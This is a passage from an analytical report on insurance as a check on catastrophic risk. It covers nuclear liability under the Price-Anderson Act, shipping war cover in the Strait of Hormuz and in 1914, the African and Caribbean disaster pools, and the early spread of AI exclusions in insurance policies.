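The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy all the private liability cover available. The Act provided up to $500 million in federal money on top of that, and capped liability at the total of the two. Congress expected the arrangement to last ten years. The latest extension, passed in 2024, lets the government offer the same protection to new reactors until the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

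Industry payments have since replaced the federal $500 million for large reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, gives the current amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---:|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Every operator, $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
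| Surcharge | Every operator, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that now provides the first layer, has no competitors. In 2025 it charged an average of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, or 0.22 percent of the coverage limit. The insurers who spoke to Trout about AI catastrophes wanted 6–10 percent, at least 27 times as much for each dollar of cover.

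The pool has had few claims to learn from. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an industry account, puts all payments since 1957 at just over $150 million, including legal costs. The pool therefore relies on its own engineers. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes inspections that help set premiums and lead to recommendations for reducing risk.

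The second layer has no money in it until an accident happens. Each operator would then owe an equal amount for every reactor it owned. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

The first layer has been enough so far. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The pools eventually paid about $71 million for the accident, roughly half of the private cover then available.

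The second layer excludes reactors smaller than 100 megawatts. The company NuScale, for example, has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Under the rules in force in early 2025, such a plant would need at most $74 million of private cover and would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere. The federal government would pay for damage above the private cover, up to a total of $560 million. The NRC has been studying whether to require more.

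### What an operator owes for its own accident

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. Private insurance pays $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. An operator with one reactor pays $100 million whether the accident was at its own plant or another operator's.

This gives the operator very little reason to take care. If each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of such an accident every year, an operator would pay an average of $950,000 a year, but only $10,000 of that comes from the risk at its own plant. Halving that risk would save it $5,000 a year. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) criticises pooling for giving operators no incentive to consider the cost of hazards peculiar to their own plants, which is almost exactly right for the second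 layer.

The way American nuclear liability is shared also weakens Trout's argument that a high cap backed by compulsory insurance exposes a company to more liability than bankruptcy would allow. Although the American cap of $16.3 billion is more than many operators could pay, the operator at fault pays only about $166 million per reactor itself, however rich it is, and its insurers and competitors pay the rest.

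Operators have far more to lose on their own sites. Faure and Skogh (1992), in *Compensation for Damages Caused by Nuclear Accidents*, cite estimates of about $1 billion for cleaning up Three Mile Island and another $1–3 billion for the loss of a nearly new reactor. Even the lower total, about $2 billion, is 28 times what insurers paid to the public. A precaution against meltdowns therefore protects the operator's investment as well as its neighbours.

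The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating each site after an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' mutual, is the only insurer that provides it. NEIL offers up to $2.75 billion a site for property damage and decontamination, and covers long shutdowns. According to the insurance rating agency AM Best, NEIL can demand ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, but has never done so. NEIL also employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses.

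### How operators came to inspect one another

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In January 2026, INPO had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

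The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years, spending two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two on their report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest came from other operators. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies, and avoided checklists because they didn't want plants to just tick boxes.

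INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant shutting down. About 40 percent of plants got a 1, and 10–15 percent got a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO kept the grades from the public, but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

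NEIL also charged plants with high grades less for insurance. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. The discount gave an operator a financial reason to improve its own plant, which the second layer of coverage under the Price-Anderson Act does not do.

Refusal of cover was a stronger threat than a higher premium. Membership of INPO was voluntary on paper, but insurance made it very hard to leave. An operator that left had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would replace INPO's oversight. No operator had ever tried this, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss ending the cover of any that did. A plant cannot meet the NRC's insurance requirement without such cover.

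### Why each operator watched the others

The nuclear commentator Devanney argues that after Three Mile Island, operators realised that the Price-Anderson Act had made them one another's insurers, and founded INPO for that reason. This was probably not their main reason, because the retrospective premium in 1979 was only $5 million per reactor and Three Mile Island didn't trigger it. Congress didn't greatly increase the premium until 1988, almost nine years after INPO was founded.

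The savings on even today's larger payments would hardly justify INPO's cost. In the example above, halving the risk at every reactor would save each owner $475,000 a year in expected payments. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or about $950,000 per reactor.

Fear of closure is a better explanation. Suppose an accident at one plant would lead the government to close all the others and that each plant is worth $2 billion to its owner. With the same odds, an operator can expect to lose almost $19 million a year from accidents at other operators' plants, about 20 times the insurance payments. Assuming that every plant would close is extreme for the United States, where Three Mile Island stopped the industry's expansion but left most plants running. But Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and Germany decided to close its own.

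The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this shared danger. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, he describes appalling safety practices before 1979 and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. He calls its method "communitarian regulation". INPO gave operators a common idea of how to run a plant responsibly, and executives did not want to fall short of it in front of people they knew. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* groups the official recommendations after Three Mile Island under Rees's categories, which include professionalism, learning from experience and the involvement of senior managers, but not insurance.

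At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, more than two years of private peer pressure from INPO achieved less than the regulator's order to shut down. INPO was the first to find pervasive problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Its inspectors reported them from December 1984, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix them. The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing its earlier warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and in 1988 the company's leaders lost their jobs.

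### What made American plants safer

American nuclear plants almost certainly became safer. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Environment and Energy*, count two core meltdowns in the United States, at the Fermi plant in Michigan in 1966 and at Three Mile Island. American power reactors had run for roughly 550 reactor-years by 1980, and have run for about 4,500 since without another meltdown. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 16 meltdowns since 1980. Two accidents are too few to establish that rate precisely, but even if the true rate were a quarter of that, the chance of having none since 1980 would be about one in 60.

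It is much harder to say why reactor safety improved. Liability insurance and its inspections had existed for more than 20 years before Three Mile Island without eliminating the practices that appalled Rees, which is good evidence that insurance alone was not enough. After 1979, the NRC tightened its rules, INPO began its inspections, and the operators expanded their mutual insurance. Engineers were also learning from experience. Heal and Kunreuther suggest that reactors are most dangerous early in the life of a design, in which case some improvement would have come anyway.

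John Gudgel has made the most direct attempt to connect insurance with nuclear safety. His dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), compares nuclear power with pollution and hospital cybersecurity and concludes that insurance can make firms in new industries safer. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (2023), he compares liability and property premiums with measures of nuclear safety and finds a relationship between them.

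A correlation between premiums and safety doesn't show which caused the other. If NRC rules made a plant safer, a competent insurer would lower the plant's premium, so the two would be correlated even if no operator had ever changed anything to get a discount. Every large American reactor also had to carry insurance, so Gudgel had no uninsured reactors for comparison. Michigan's fuel tanks are better evidence about premiums, because the neighbouring states kept a different system.

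France is an imperfect comparison with the United States. Around 1990 it limited an operator's liability to about $10 million, according to Faure and Skogh, and one state-owned company ran nearly all its reactors. That company faced little of the financial pressure that American insurers could apply, yet France has not had a meltdown since 1980. The French plants had a strong operator and a government that depended on them for most of the country's electricity. High liability limits are therefore probably not essential to running reactors safely.

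At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses $960,000 in sales, nearly as much as it pays American Nuclear Insurers in a year. An inspector who can close a plant for a month therefore has a much stronger hold on its managers than an underwriter who can double that premium. The oil spill commission also concluded that the main motive for safety was the fear that the public and the government would not tolerate many accidents. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits improvement over the previous two decades partly to operators' own culture, the NRC and INPO. It does not credit the industry's mutual insurer. An industry has reasons to flatter itself and its regulator, but no obvious reason to leave out its own insurer.

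On this evidence, fear of closure gave operators the motive to improve, while the NRC and INPO found faults and made operators correct them. Insurance played a supporting role, as NEIL's discounts rewarded good grades and its conditions kept every operator in INPO. The liability cover that protects the public probably did the least, although it most resembles the proposals for AI developers.

These institutions could still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years, although the NRC, INPO and insurers all inspected the plant.

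### The subsidy hidden in the cap

Operators don't have to insure against damage above the cap, so critics regard the Price-Anderson Act as a subsidy. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell tried to measure it in 1990. They used the premiums that operators paid for limited cover to infer how likely insurers thought accidents of various sizes were, then calculated what unlimited cover would cost. Their estimates reached $33 million a year per reactor, in 2001 dollars.

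In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that this calculation was based on a misreading of the insurance arrangements. Correcting the mistake reduced the estimates about tenfold. But Heyes wrote in the magazine Regulation in 2002 that he did not think his own figure was any closer to the truth. The method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the real odds of a catastrophe and has priced the policy accordingly, and Heyes wrote that no such person exists.

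The answer depends almost entirely on those odds. The cap was then about $9.5 billion, and Heyes put the worst case at $100 billion. If the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 each year, the uninsured part has an expected cost of about $9 million a year per reactor. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is about $90,000.

Heyes thought the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is hard to reconcile with either academic estimate. A large reactor produces nearly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even the higher estimate, $33 million, comes to only about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The World Nuclear Association reports that insurers have suggested they could provide another $10–15 billion of cover for 0.1–0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $8–16 million a year for a large reactor. That price falls between the two academic estimates,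 but the extra cover still would not be enough for the worst accidents. The association also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the subsidy is probably worth less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

Heyes is right to reject the argument, made by some defenders of the Act, that there is no subsidy because no accident has ever exceeded the cap. If the government paid for somebody's car insurance, that person would be better off even in a year without a crash.

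The size of the subsidy matters less for safety than its effect on an operator's decisions. Suppose a precaution would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage to the public and destroys a $5 billion plant. The precaution would be worth $5 million a year to the public. Under the present Act, if premiums reflect risk exactly, the operator would save $250,000 a year in expected damage to its plant, $25,000 in liability insurance and about $8,000 in retrospective premiums. The total, $283,000, is less than 6 percent of the benefit to the public.

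Without insurance or a cap, the operator's incentive would depend on its wealth. A company with $20 billion could lose all of it, so the precaution would save it $1 million a year. The Act therefore removes more than 70 percent of this company's incentive. A company that owned nothing except the plant would save only $250,000 without the Act, so the Act makes it slightly more careful. With or without the Act, neither company would pay close to $5 million for the precaution unless the regulator required it. Heyes also concludes that the burden falls on regulators, though he is sceptical of them too.

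### Fukushima and the cover in place

Japan did not cap its operators' liability. Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was strictly liable for all the damage it caused unless the government excused it because of an exceptional natural disaster. But it only had to have ¥120 billion available to pay claims. The World Nuclear Association reports that by late 2025, people affected by the 2011 accident had received more than ¥11 trillion in compensation, over 90 times that amount. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost, including decontamination and dismantling the reactors, at ¥23.4 trillion.

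Japan's private nuclear policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, which the government covered under a separate contract. Private insurers therefore had no money at stake in the height of the sea wall at Fukushima. They became more cautious only after the disaster. In August 2011 the Japanese insurance pool said it would not renew Tepco's policy, and the company had to deposit ¥120 billion in cash instead.

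The government set up a new body to pay the victims, using state-backed bonds and contributions from Tepco and other nuclear operators. Japan's auditors said in 2022 that Tepco's repayments could take up to 42 years. Unlimited liability had neither prevented the accident nor made Tepco able to pay for it. This is the judgment-proof problem on a very large scale, and it counts against relying on unlimited liability without much more insurance behind it.

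The World Nuclear Association blames part of the cost on the government, which it says kept people away from areas with little radiation and compensated them generously. This may be partly right, although the association represents the industry that would otherwise pay. An insurer still has to allow for such decisions, because it must pay what the law requires even if an engineer would consider that unreasonable.

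American cover would have paid for more of the damage from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, but not all of it. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the accident did more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Any compensation beyond that would depend on a vote in Congress.

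When a Japanese fuel plant had an uncontrolled nuclear reaction in 1999, insurance paid ¥1 billion and the parent company paid the other ¥13.5 billion. In 1992, Faure and Skogh compared the liability limits in European treaties with an American government study that implied damages of about $21 billion for an average serious accident and $695 billion for a very large one. They argued that low limits would give operators too little reason to prevent accidents and leave victims uncompensated, and they proposed a new treaty.

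European limits have risen a great deal since then. The table compares Faure and Skogh's figures with those of the World Nuclear Association.

| Country | Around 1990 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | $10 million | €700 million |
| United Kingdom | $95 million | €1 billion, rising to €1.2 billion in 2027 |
| Belgium | $100 million | €1.2 billion |
| Sweden | $130 million insured | About $1.4 billion insured |
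| Germany | Unlimited, $250 million insured | Unlimited, €2.5 billion guaranteed |

Much of the increase comes from amendments to the Paris Convention and its companion treaty. Governments signed the amendments in 2004, but they took effect only in January 2022. They set the current total of €1.5 billion in private and public cover, make environmental damage and economic losses eligible for compensation, and let countries join without capping liability.

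India, which is outside the Paris Convention, has changed its law too. In December 2025 it repealed a rule that foreign reactor companies had long disliked, which let operators recover damages from their suppliers. India now caps an operator's liability at up to 30 billion rupees, depending on the size of the reactor, and a fund financed by a levy on nuclear power helps to pay for damage above that. In October 2025 Britain joined a separate compensation treaty that already included the United States, Japan and India.

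Even the new European total would have covered only about 2 percent of the damage that the Congressional Research Service cites for Fukushima. Higher limits will make operators more careful only if premiums depend on how they run their plants and taxpayers don't pay those premiums. In France the state owns the company that runs the reactors, so the government that regulates them would ultimately pay any increase.

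## Insurance and the conduct of states: shipping, war cover and disaster pools

An insurer can raise a company's premium or refuse to cover it. A government can respond to either by paying the losses itself, changing the law or going without insurance. There is no clear case of insurance persuading a government not to fight. Shipping provides the longest record of insurance in wartime, because merchant ships have carried private cover through most modern wars. More recently, groups of states have begun to insure one another against hurricanes and drought, which is how Royce hoped mutual insurance between nations would start.

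### Why ports ask for insurance

A shipowner usually buys one policy for damage to the ship and another for harm to other people. The second normally comes from a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners. The club pays for injured crew, oil spills, wrecks and damaged cargo. Twelve of these clubs form the International Group, which covers about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Tizes's *The Insurance Chokepoint*.

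Treaties of 1992 and 2001 require shipowners to prove they could pay for pollution. The owner's insurance club sends a "Blue Card" to the country where the ship is registered, which issues a certificate that inspectors check when the ship enters port. A tanker without recognised cover can still sail, but it may have nowhere to unload. This insurance mandate is much like those proposed for AI developers, and it works because so many ports enforce it. It is less strict for governments than for companies, because the 1992 treaty lets a state vouch for its own ships and a country can accept a guarantee from someone other than a club.

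### Tankers carrying Iranian oil

In July 2012 the European Union banned its insurers and reinsurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil, to press Iran to limit its nuclear programme. The ban affected most of the world's tankers, because even shipowners' insurance clubs outside Europe depended on European reinsurance.

Iran's customers found ways around the insurance ban. Japan passed a law that guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of liability for each tanker bringing Iranian oil to Japan. India let its state-owned insurers offer smaller policies. South Korea stopped buying for about two months, then had Iran deliver the oil in Iranian tankers. Iran's oil exports still fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, and in November 2013 Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear work.

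This is the best evidence that losing insurance can help to change a government's policy, but it is hard to say how much the insurance mattered. Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States was punishing banks that handled the payments. Insurers stopped because governments ordered them to, not because they had decided that Iranian oil was too risky, so the case shows the power of sanctions more than the judgment of underwriters. Iran later came to rely on a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, which made the same threat less effective the next time.

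### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran said it would attack ships that used the strait. The next day, several P&I clubs, including Gard, Skuld and NorthStandard, gave notice that they would cancel war cover in the Gulf from March 5 (Insurance Journal, *Ship Insurers Cancel War Risk Cover Due to Iran Conflict*, 2026). *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (Lin, 2026) reports that daily passages fell from an average of 135 in February to fewer than ten in early March.

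Insurers' cancellations were narrower than the headlines suggested, although Small Wars Journal published an argument that insurers had closed the strait. Lloyd's Market Association (2026), the trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's, said that shipowners' ordinary liability cover from the clubs could not be cancelled. War policies on the ships themselves have a cancellation clause so that insurers can charge very little in peacetime and set a new price when fighting starts. Schuler (2026), in *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages*, reports that about 1,000 ships, with hulls together worth more than $25 billion, were in or near the Gulf at the time. Losing one in ten of them would have cost insurers $2.5 billion for the hulls alone.

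Eighty-eight percent of the Lloyd's war insurers that answered the association's survey were still willing to cover hulls. The association said ships were staying put because captains and owners feared for their crews. At least 11 people had died by then. Underwriters have an interest in saying this, since they don't want to be blamed for an oil shortage, but three other facts support the claim.

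The first is the price. At the height of the conflict, some owners paid as much as 10 percent of a ship's value for one passage, up from a fraction of a percent before the war, according to *Hormuz Ship Insurance Demand Drops as Owners Get Nervous* (Longley and Kehnscherper, 2026). At that rate, cover for a $100 million tanker carrying two million barrels comes to $5 a barrel, which is a lot, but buyers who were short of oil could have paid it.

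Demand for cover also fell when the danger rose. After a ceasefire nearly collapsed in early July, brokers told Longley and Kehnscherper that fewer owners were asking for quotes, although insurers were still offering terms and one broker had seen little change in price. If a shortage of insurance had been keeping ships in port, owners would have kept asking for it.

Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had recovered by October even though attacks kept insurance premiums high, according to EconoTimes' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Recovers as Attacks Keep Insurance Premiums High*. The article quotes one security consultant's estimate that about 3 percent of vessels had been targeted.

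Tizes replies that danger and insurance work together. A high premium can lead a bank to refuse to finance a cargo, or a charterer to use a clause that lets it cancel the voyage, so traffic can fall without any insurer refusing cover. Tizes points to the Red Sea, where big container lines were still sailing around Africa at the end of 2025, after Yemen's Houthi movement announced a ceasefire. This explanation may well be right for the Red Sea, where ships had another route, but the shipping lines may also simply not have trusted the ceasefire.

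Claims Journal's *Sources* (2026) reports that in July some war underwriters told shipping companies to pause voyages through the strait. This may have prevented some losses by keeping ships away from mines. But owners who ignored insurers altogether kept sailing. More than 60 percent of the larger cargo ships that crossed in the first weeks had some link to Iran or had negotiated its consent, and many of those sailing west belonged to the shadow fleet.

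### Effects on the decision to fight

None of this restrained the governments at war. The clubs sent their notices after the first attacks, and shipowners and their customers bore the higher premiums, not the American, Israeli or Iranian governments. A government might have hesitated if it expected its own country's trade to suffer, but it would have had that reason to hesitate without any insurance market.

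War premiums may have helped Iran. Tizes argues that Iran set out to make passage too expensive rather than to sink ships, and cites a March 11 attack that disabled a Thai vessel's rudder and propeller. If a few cheap attacks can raise the cost of every voyage, insurance spreads their effect across the whole trade. Royce expected insurers with a stake in peace to have nearly the opposite effect.

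The loss of trade probably pushed both sides to negotiate, since the preliminary agreement they signed on June 18 aimed to restore cargo through the strait. Insurance was a small part of that loss. *Marine insurers count $2bn bill* (Sellers, 2026) puts the cost to marine insurers at $2 billion by September. The agreement lasted less than a month. On July 13 the United States said it was reinstating its blockade of Iranian shipping, according to *Trump Says US Reinstates Blockade of Strait of Hormuz* (Elwelly, Ramadan and Jackson, 2026).

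### German ships insured in London

Before the First World War, British underwriters insured a very large amount of German shipping, and some of the policies covered war. If the Royal Navy sank a German steamer worth £100,000, Lloyd's might have to pay for it. If insurance can discourage states from fighting, this arrangement ought to have discouraged Britain and Germany.

In 1905 German newspapers suggested that the policies would be worthless in a war with Britain, because British law would treat payment as trading with the enemy. The underwriters advertised in Germany, promising to pay in war as in peace. A few years later the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, asked the government's lawyers who was right. The Committee's *Opinion of the Law Officers of the Crown* records the question.

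The lawyers agreed with the German newspapers. They said that a policy covering war in general did not cover capture by the British, and that a policy expressly covering it was invalid. They relied on cases from the wars with France a century earlier, and held that nobody could legally contract to relieve an enemy of damage done by British forces. The committee still worried that underwriters might pay anyway to protect their reputation. It asked whether the Crown could license such payments, but noted that company directors could not safely make illegal ones.

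The British state therefore knew before the war began that it would not have to weigh its insurers' losses against the value of sinking German ships, because its courts would cancel what the insurers owed on them. Royce's trustees were meant to interpret their own policies without appeal, but any money they held in a country at war would have been subject to the same kind of law.

### When governments replace the insurer

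The British government also had to decide what to do if private insurers would not cover British ships. A Treasury committee had rejected a national guarantee in 1908. The Admiralty later warned that the capture of ships would drive up shipping prices and then food prices, and that hunger at home could lose Britain the war. A new committee then had to design a scheme to keep British ships from sitting idle in wartime for lack of cover. Its report, the Committee of Imperial Defence's *Insurance of British Shipping in Time of War*, became the basis of the scheme Britain adopted in August 1914.

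The shipowners' mutual clubs would go on issuing policies, but the state would take 80 percent of the risk on hulls and 80 percent of the premiums. It would also open an office to insure cargo at a flat rate of between 1 and 5 percent, whatever the cargo or destination. A flat rate gives an owner no reason to choose a safer route, so the committee required insured ships to obey the Admiralty on when to sail, which route to take and where to stop. It reasoned that whoever bore most of the risk should control the ships. The United States set up its own war-risk bureau in September 1914, while it was still neutral.

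The American response in 2026 was similar. On March 3, two days before the clubs' cancellations took effect, President Trump ordered a government agency, the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), to insure Gulf shipping. The DFC offered $20 billion of reinsurance and chose the insurer Chubb to set prices and issue policies (Chubb, 2026). In April six more American insurers joined, which doubled the total to $40 billion (Cueto, *DFC, Chubb expand maritime reinsurance to $40 billion*).

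| Case | Problem with private cover | What the government offered | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1914 | Planners feared there would be too little | 80 percent of the risk on hulls, and a state office for cargo | Obedience to Admiralty orders |
| Japan, 2012 | European law forbade it | Up to $7.6 billion of liability for each tanker | Delivery of Iranian oil to Japan |
| United States, 2026 | Insurers cancelled it and raised the price | Reinsurance of $20 billion, later $40 billion with private partners | Checks on owners, crew and cargo, and travel in naval convoys |

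The American scheme had hardly covered any ships by mid-June. Tizes explains that it was tied to convoys, and that the only convoy operation until then lasted less than 48 hours, with two confirmed passages. Meanwhile, commercial insurers added capacity, including $1 billion of war cover launched in London in April, according to AFP's *London insurers launch USD1 billion war cover for Hormuz shipping* (2026). This is more evidence that owners lacked safety rather than insurance. Britain's 1914 scheme had the advantage of a navy that largely controlled the sea.

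In all three cases the government stepped in to keep trade moving, and in the two wars this made fighting easier to sustain. Insurers can therefore stop a shipowner for a few weeks by refusing cover, but a rich state that wants the voyage to go ahead can take over the risk. This does not work for a state that lacks the money or credit, or whose ships must call at ports that reject its guarantee.

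Companies have come to expect governments to provide cover when insurers withdraw it. Standard airline policies end automatically after any hostile nuclear detonation, however small and wherever it happens. The broker Gallagher arranged a $1 billion replacement policy to get aircraft flying again, and about 110 airlines bought it. According to Gallagher's head of aerospace in Insurance Day's *Sky's the limit with a tactical nuke*, others declined mostly because they assumed governments would provide cover, as the United States did after September 11. The clause would ground aircraft around the world after a nuclear attack, but most of the cost would fall on airlines, which have no say in whether a government uses the weapon.

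### African Risk Capacity

African Risk Capacity (ARC) is the closest thing to a mutual insurer that sets conditions for governments. The African Union created it in 2012 to pay for emergency aid after droughts, and Germany and Britain lent most of the starting capital for its insurance company. Most African governments have signed its treaty, but far fewer buy cover in any year.

A government must first write a plan showing how it would spend a payout, for example by handing out food or selling subsidised animal feed. Experts review the plan, and ARC's governing board must approve it. The government then chooses how much cover to buy. After each rainy season, a computer model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people drought has affected, and ARC pays if the estimated cost of helping them passes an agreed level. The government must submit a more detailed plan before it receives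 the money.

Kenya, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal formed the first pool in 2014. The rains failed in the Sahel that year, and ARC paid Mauritania, Niger and Senegal $26 million in early 2015, before aid agencies had finished raising money for the drought. The payout was more than three times what the three countries had paid in premiums.

Malawi fared much worse. It paid a premium of about $4.7 million for the 2015–16 season, and in April 2016 its president declared a national emergency. More than six million people needed food aid, but ARC used its model to estimate that about 21,000 were affected, so no payment was due. An investigation found that the model assumed a slower-growing maize than most farmers had planted. ARC corrected this and agreed to pay $8.1 million, which arrived in January 2017, about nine months after the declaration. The charity ActionAid argued that Malawi should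 have spent the premium on its existing aid programmes.

Malawi then dropped out for a time, as did Kenya, which had bought cover for two years without receiving a payout. Kenya had no policy when it declared a drought emergency in February 2017. Governments find it hard to defend a premium that has brought no visible benefit, and a minister who cancels it can spend the money before the next election. Donors have since paid part of many countries' premiums, which helped Malawi return.

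The evidence on whether governments prepared better is mixed. Daniel Clarke and Ruth Vargas Hill, who studied the costs and benefits before ARC opened, expected good contingency plans to matter at least as much as the insurance. Oxford Policy Management, which evaluated ARC for the British government, credited it with teaching officials to model droughts and write plans, but found less evidence that the plans had changed how governments responded. Payouts have sometimes reached families late, which defeats much of their purpose. The plans also cover only what happens after a drought, and ARC does not require governments to build reservoirs or store grain.

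ARC has still shown that sovereign governments will let an outside body approve their plans in exchange for cover. It is less clear that they would do so if they had to pay the full price without help from donors.

### The Caribbean pool

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF) opened in 2007, after Hurricane Ivan did damage in Grenada worth about twice the country's yearly output. It began with 16 governments, and several in Central America have joined since. It mainly covers hurricanes, earthquakes and heavy rain, and aims to pay within 14 days. By early 2025 it had paid out about $390 million. Unlike ARC, it doesn't make governments submit a plan before they buy cover.

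CCRIF has also failed to cover some losses. Jamaica received nothing after Hurricane Dean in 2007 because the model's estimate of the damage was too low to trigger a payment. CCRIF later changed its model and added separate cover for rain. Its payouts are small compared with the damage.

| Disaster | Pool | Payout | Cost of the disaster | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | CCRIF | $7.75 million | About $8 billion in damage and losses | 0.1% |
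| Malawi drought, 2016 | ARC | $8.1 million | About $395 million for aid | 2% |
| Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica, 2025 | CCRIF | $92 million | About $8.8 billion in damage | 1% |

These payments are meant to keep a government running for a few weeks, not to rebuild the country. Haiti's money arrived within about two weeks, when its government could barely function.

Both pools avoid moral hazard by paying according to the strength of the storm or the lack of rain, regardless of the damage. Suppose a hurricane triggers a payment of $20 million. If a government has strengthened its schools and hospitals, so that the storm does $60 million of damage instead of $100 million, it still receives $20 million and keeps the entire benefit of its precautions. If the insurer instead paid a fifth of the actual damage, the payment would fall from $20 million to $12 million, and the government would lose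 $8 million of that benefit.

Although this design removes a reason for governments to be careless, it does little to encourage them to reduce risk. A CCRIF premium depends on the modelled risk of storms and earthquakes and on how much cover the government buys, so enforcing a building code would be unlikely to lower it soon. The pools have probably helped governments respond faster without much reducing the initial damage from disasters.

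### What the pools imply for insurance against war

Governments cannot cause a hurricane to collect a payout, but they can start wars, provoke them or let them continue. A war insurer therefore could not base payouts on a measurement outside its members' control. It would have to decide who attacked first, as Royce's trustees would have done, or pay both sides. ARC took months to settle a dispute about maize with a member that could not have caused the drought. A dispute over who attacked first would involve more money and less reliable evidence.

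Royce also hoped that insuring one another against natural disasters would make governments loyal enough to insure against war as well. CCRIF has run for almost two decades and ARC has offered insurance for more than one, but neither has moved towards covering war between its members. Both have had to work hard just to keep governments paying for drought and storm cover. The members of CCRIF were mostly on good terms before they joined, so the peace among them is weak evidence of the pool's effect.

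A pool that pays 1 percent of the damage from one hurricane also could not offer a government enough to change its mind about a war it thought necessary. Covering half the damage would require premiums that poor members could not afford. Rich members would probably insure themselves, as Royce's colleague predicted and as governments did in the shipping cases.

ARC's advance approval of plans is the practice most worth copying. A pool of friendly states might refuse to insure a member against a laboratory accident until it had approved the member's plan for containing one. The plan would limit the damage from an accident, which a premium alone would not do. But the government would have no new reason to prevent the accident unless the pool also inspected the laboratory, and neither ARC nor CCRIF has tried to supervise its members so closely.

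## What AI insurers have done so far

The disaster pools barely supervise the governments they insure, but some AI insurers won't sell a policy until somebody has tested the customer's system. These insurers mostly cover businesses that use AI or build products with it. Companies that train frontier models can buy cover for only a tiny part of the harm they might cause, and most business policies still don't mention AI.

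### Exclusions, explicit cover and silence

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, spent much of 2026 reading the policy wording that American insurers file with state regulators. Hinton (2026) summarises their report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Some insurers exclude AI losses and others explicitly cover them, but the largest group does neither. The same insurer may also treat AI differently across kinds of policy. Romanosky and Robinson found the exclusions in the filings but had to infer by elimination which insurers were silent on AI.

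AI exclusions spread quickly in 2026. In January Verisk, whose standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups applied to exclude AI, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of these requests. W.R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so its customers could lose their cover because somebody suing them mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

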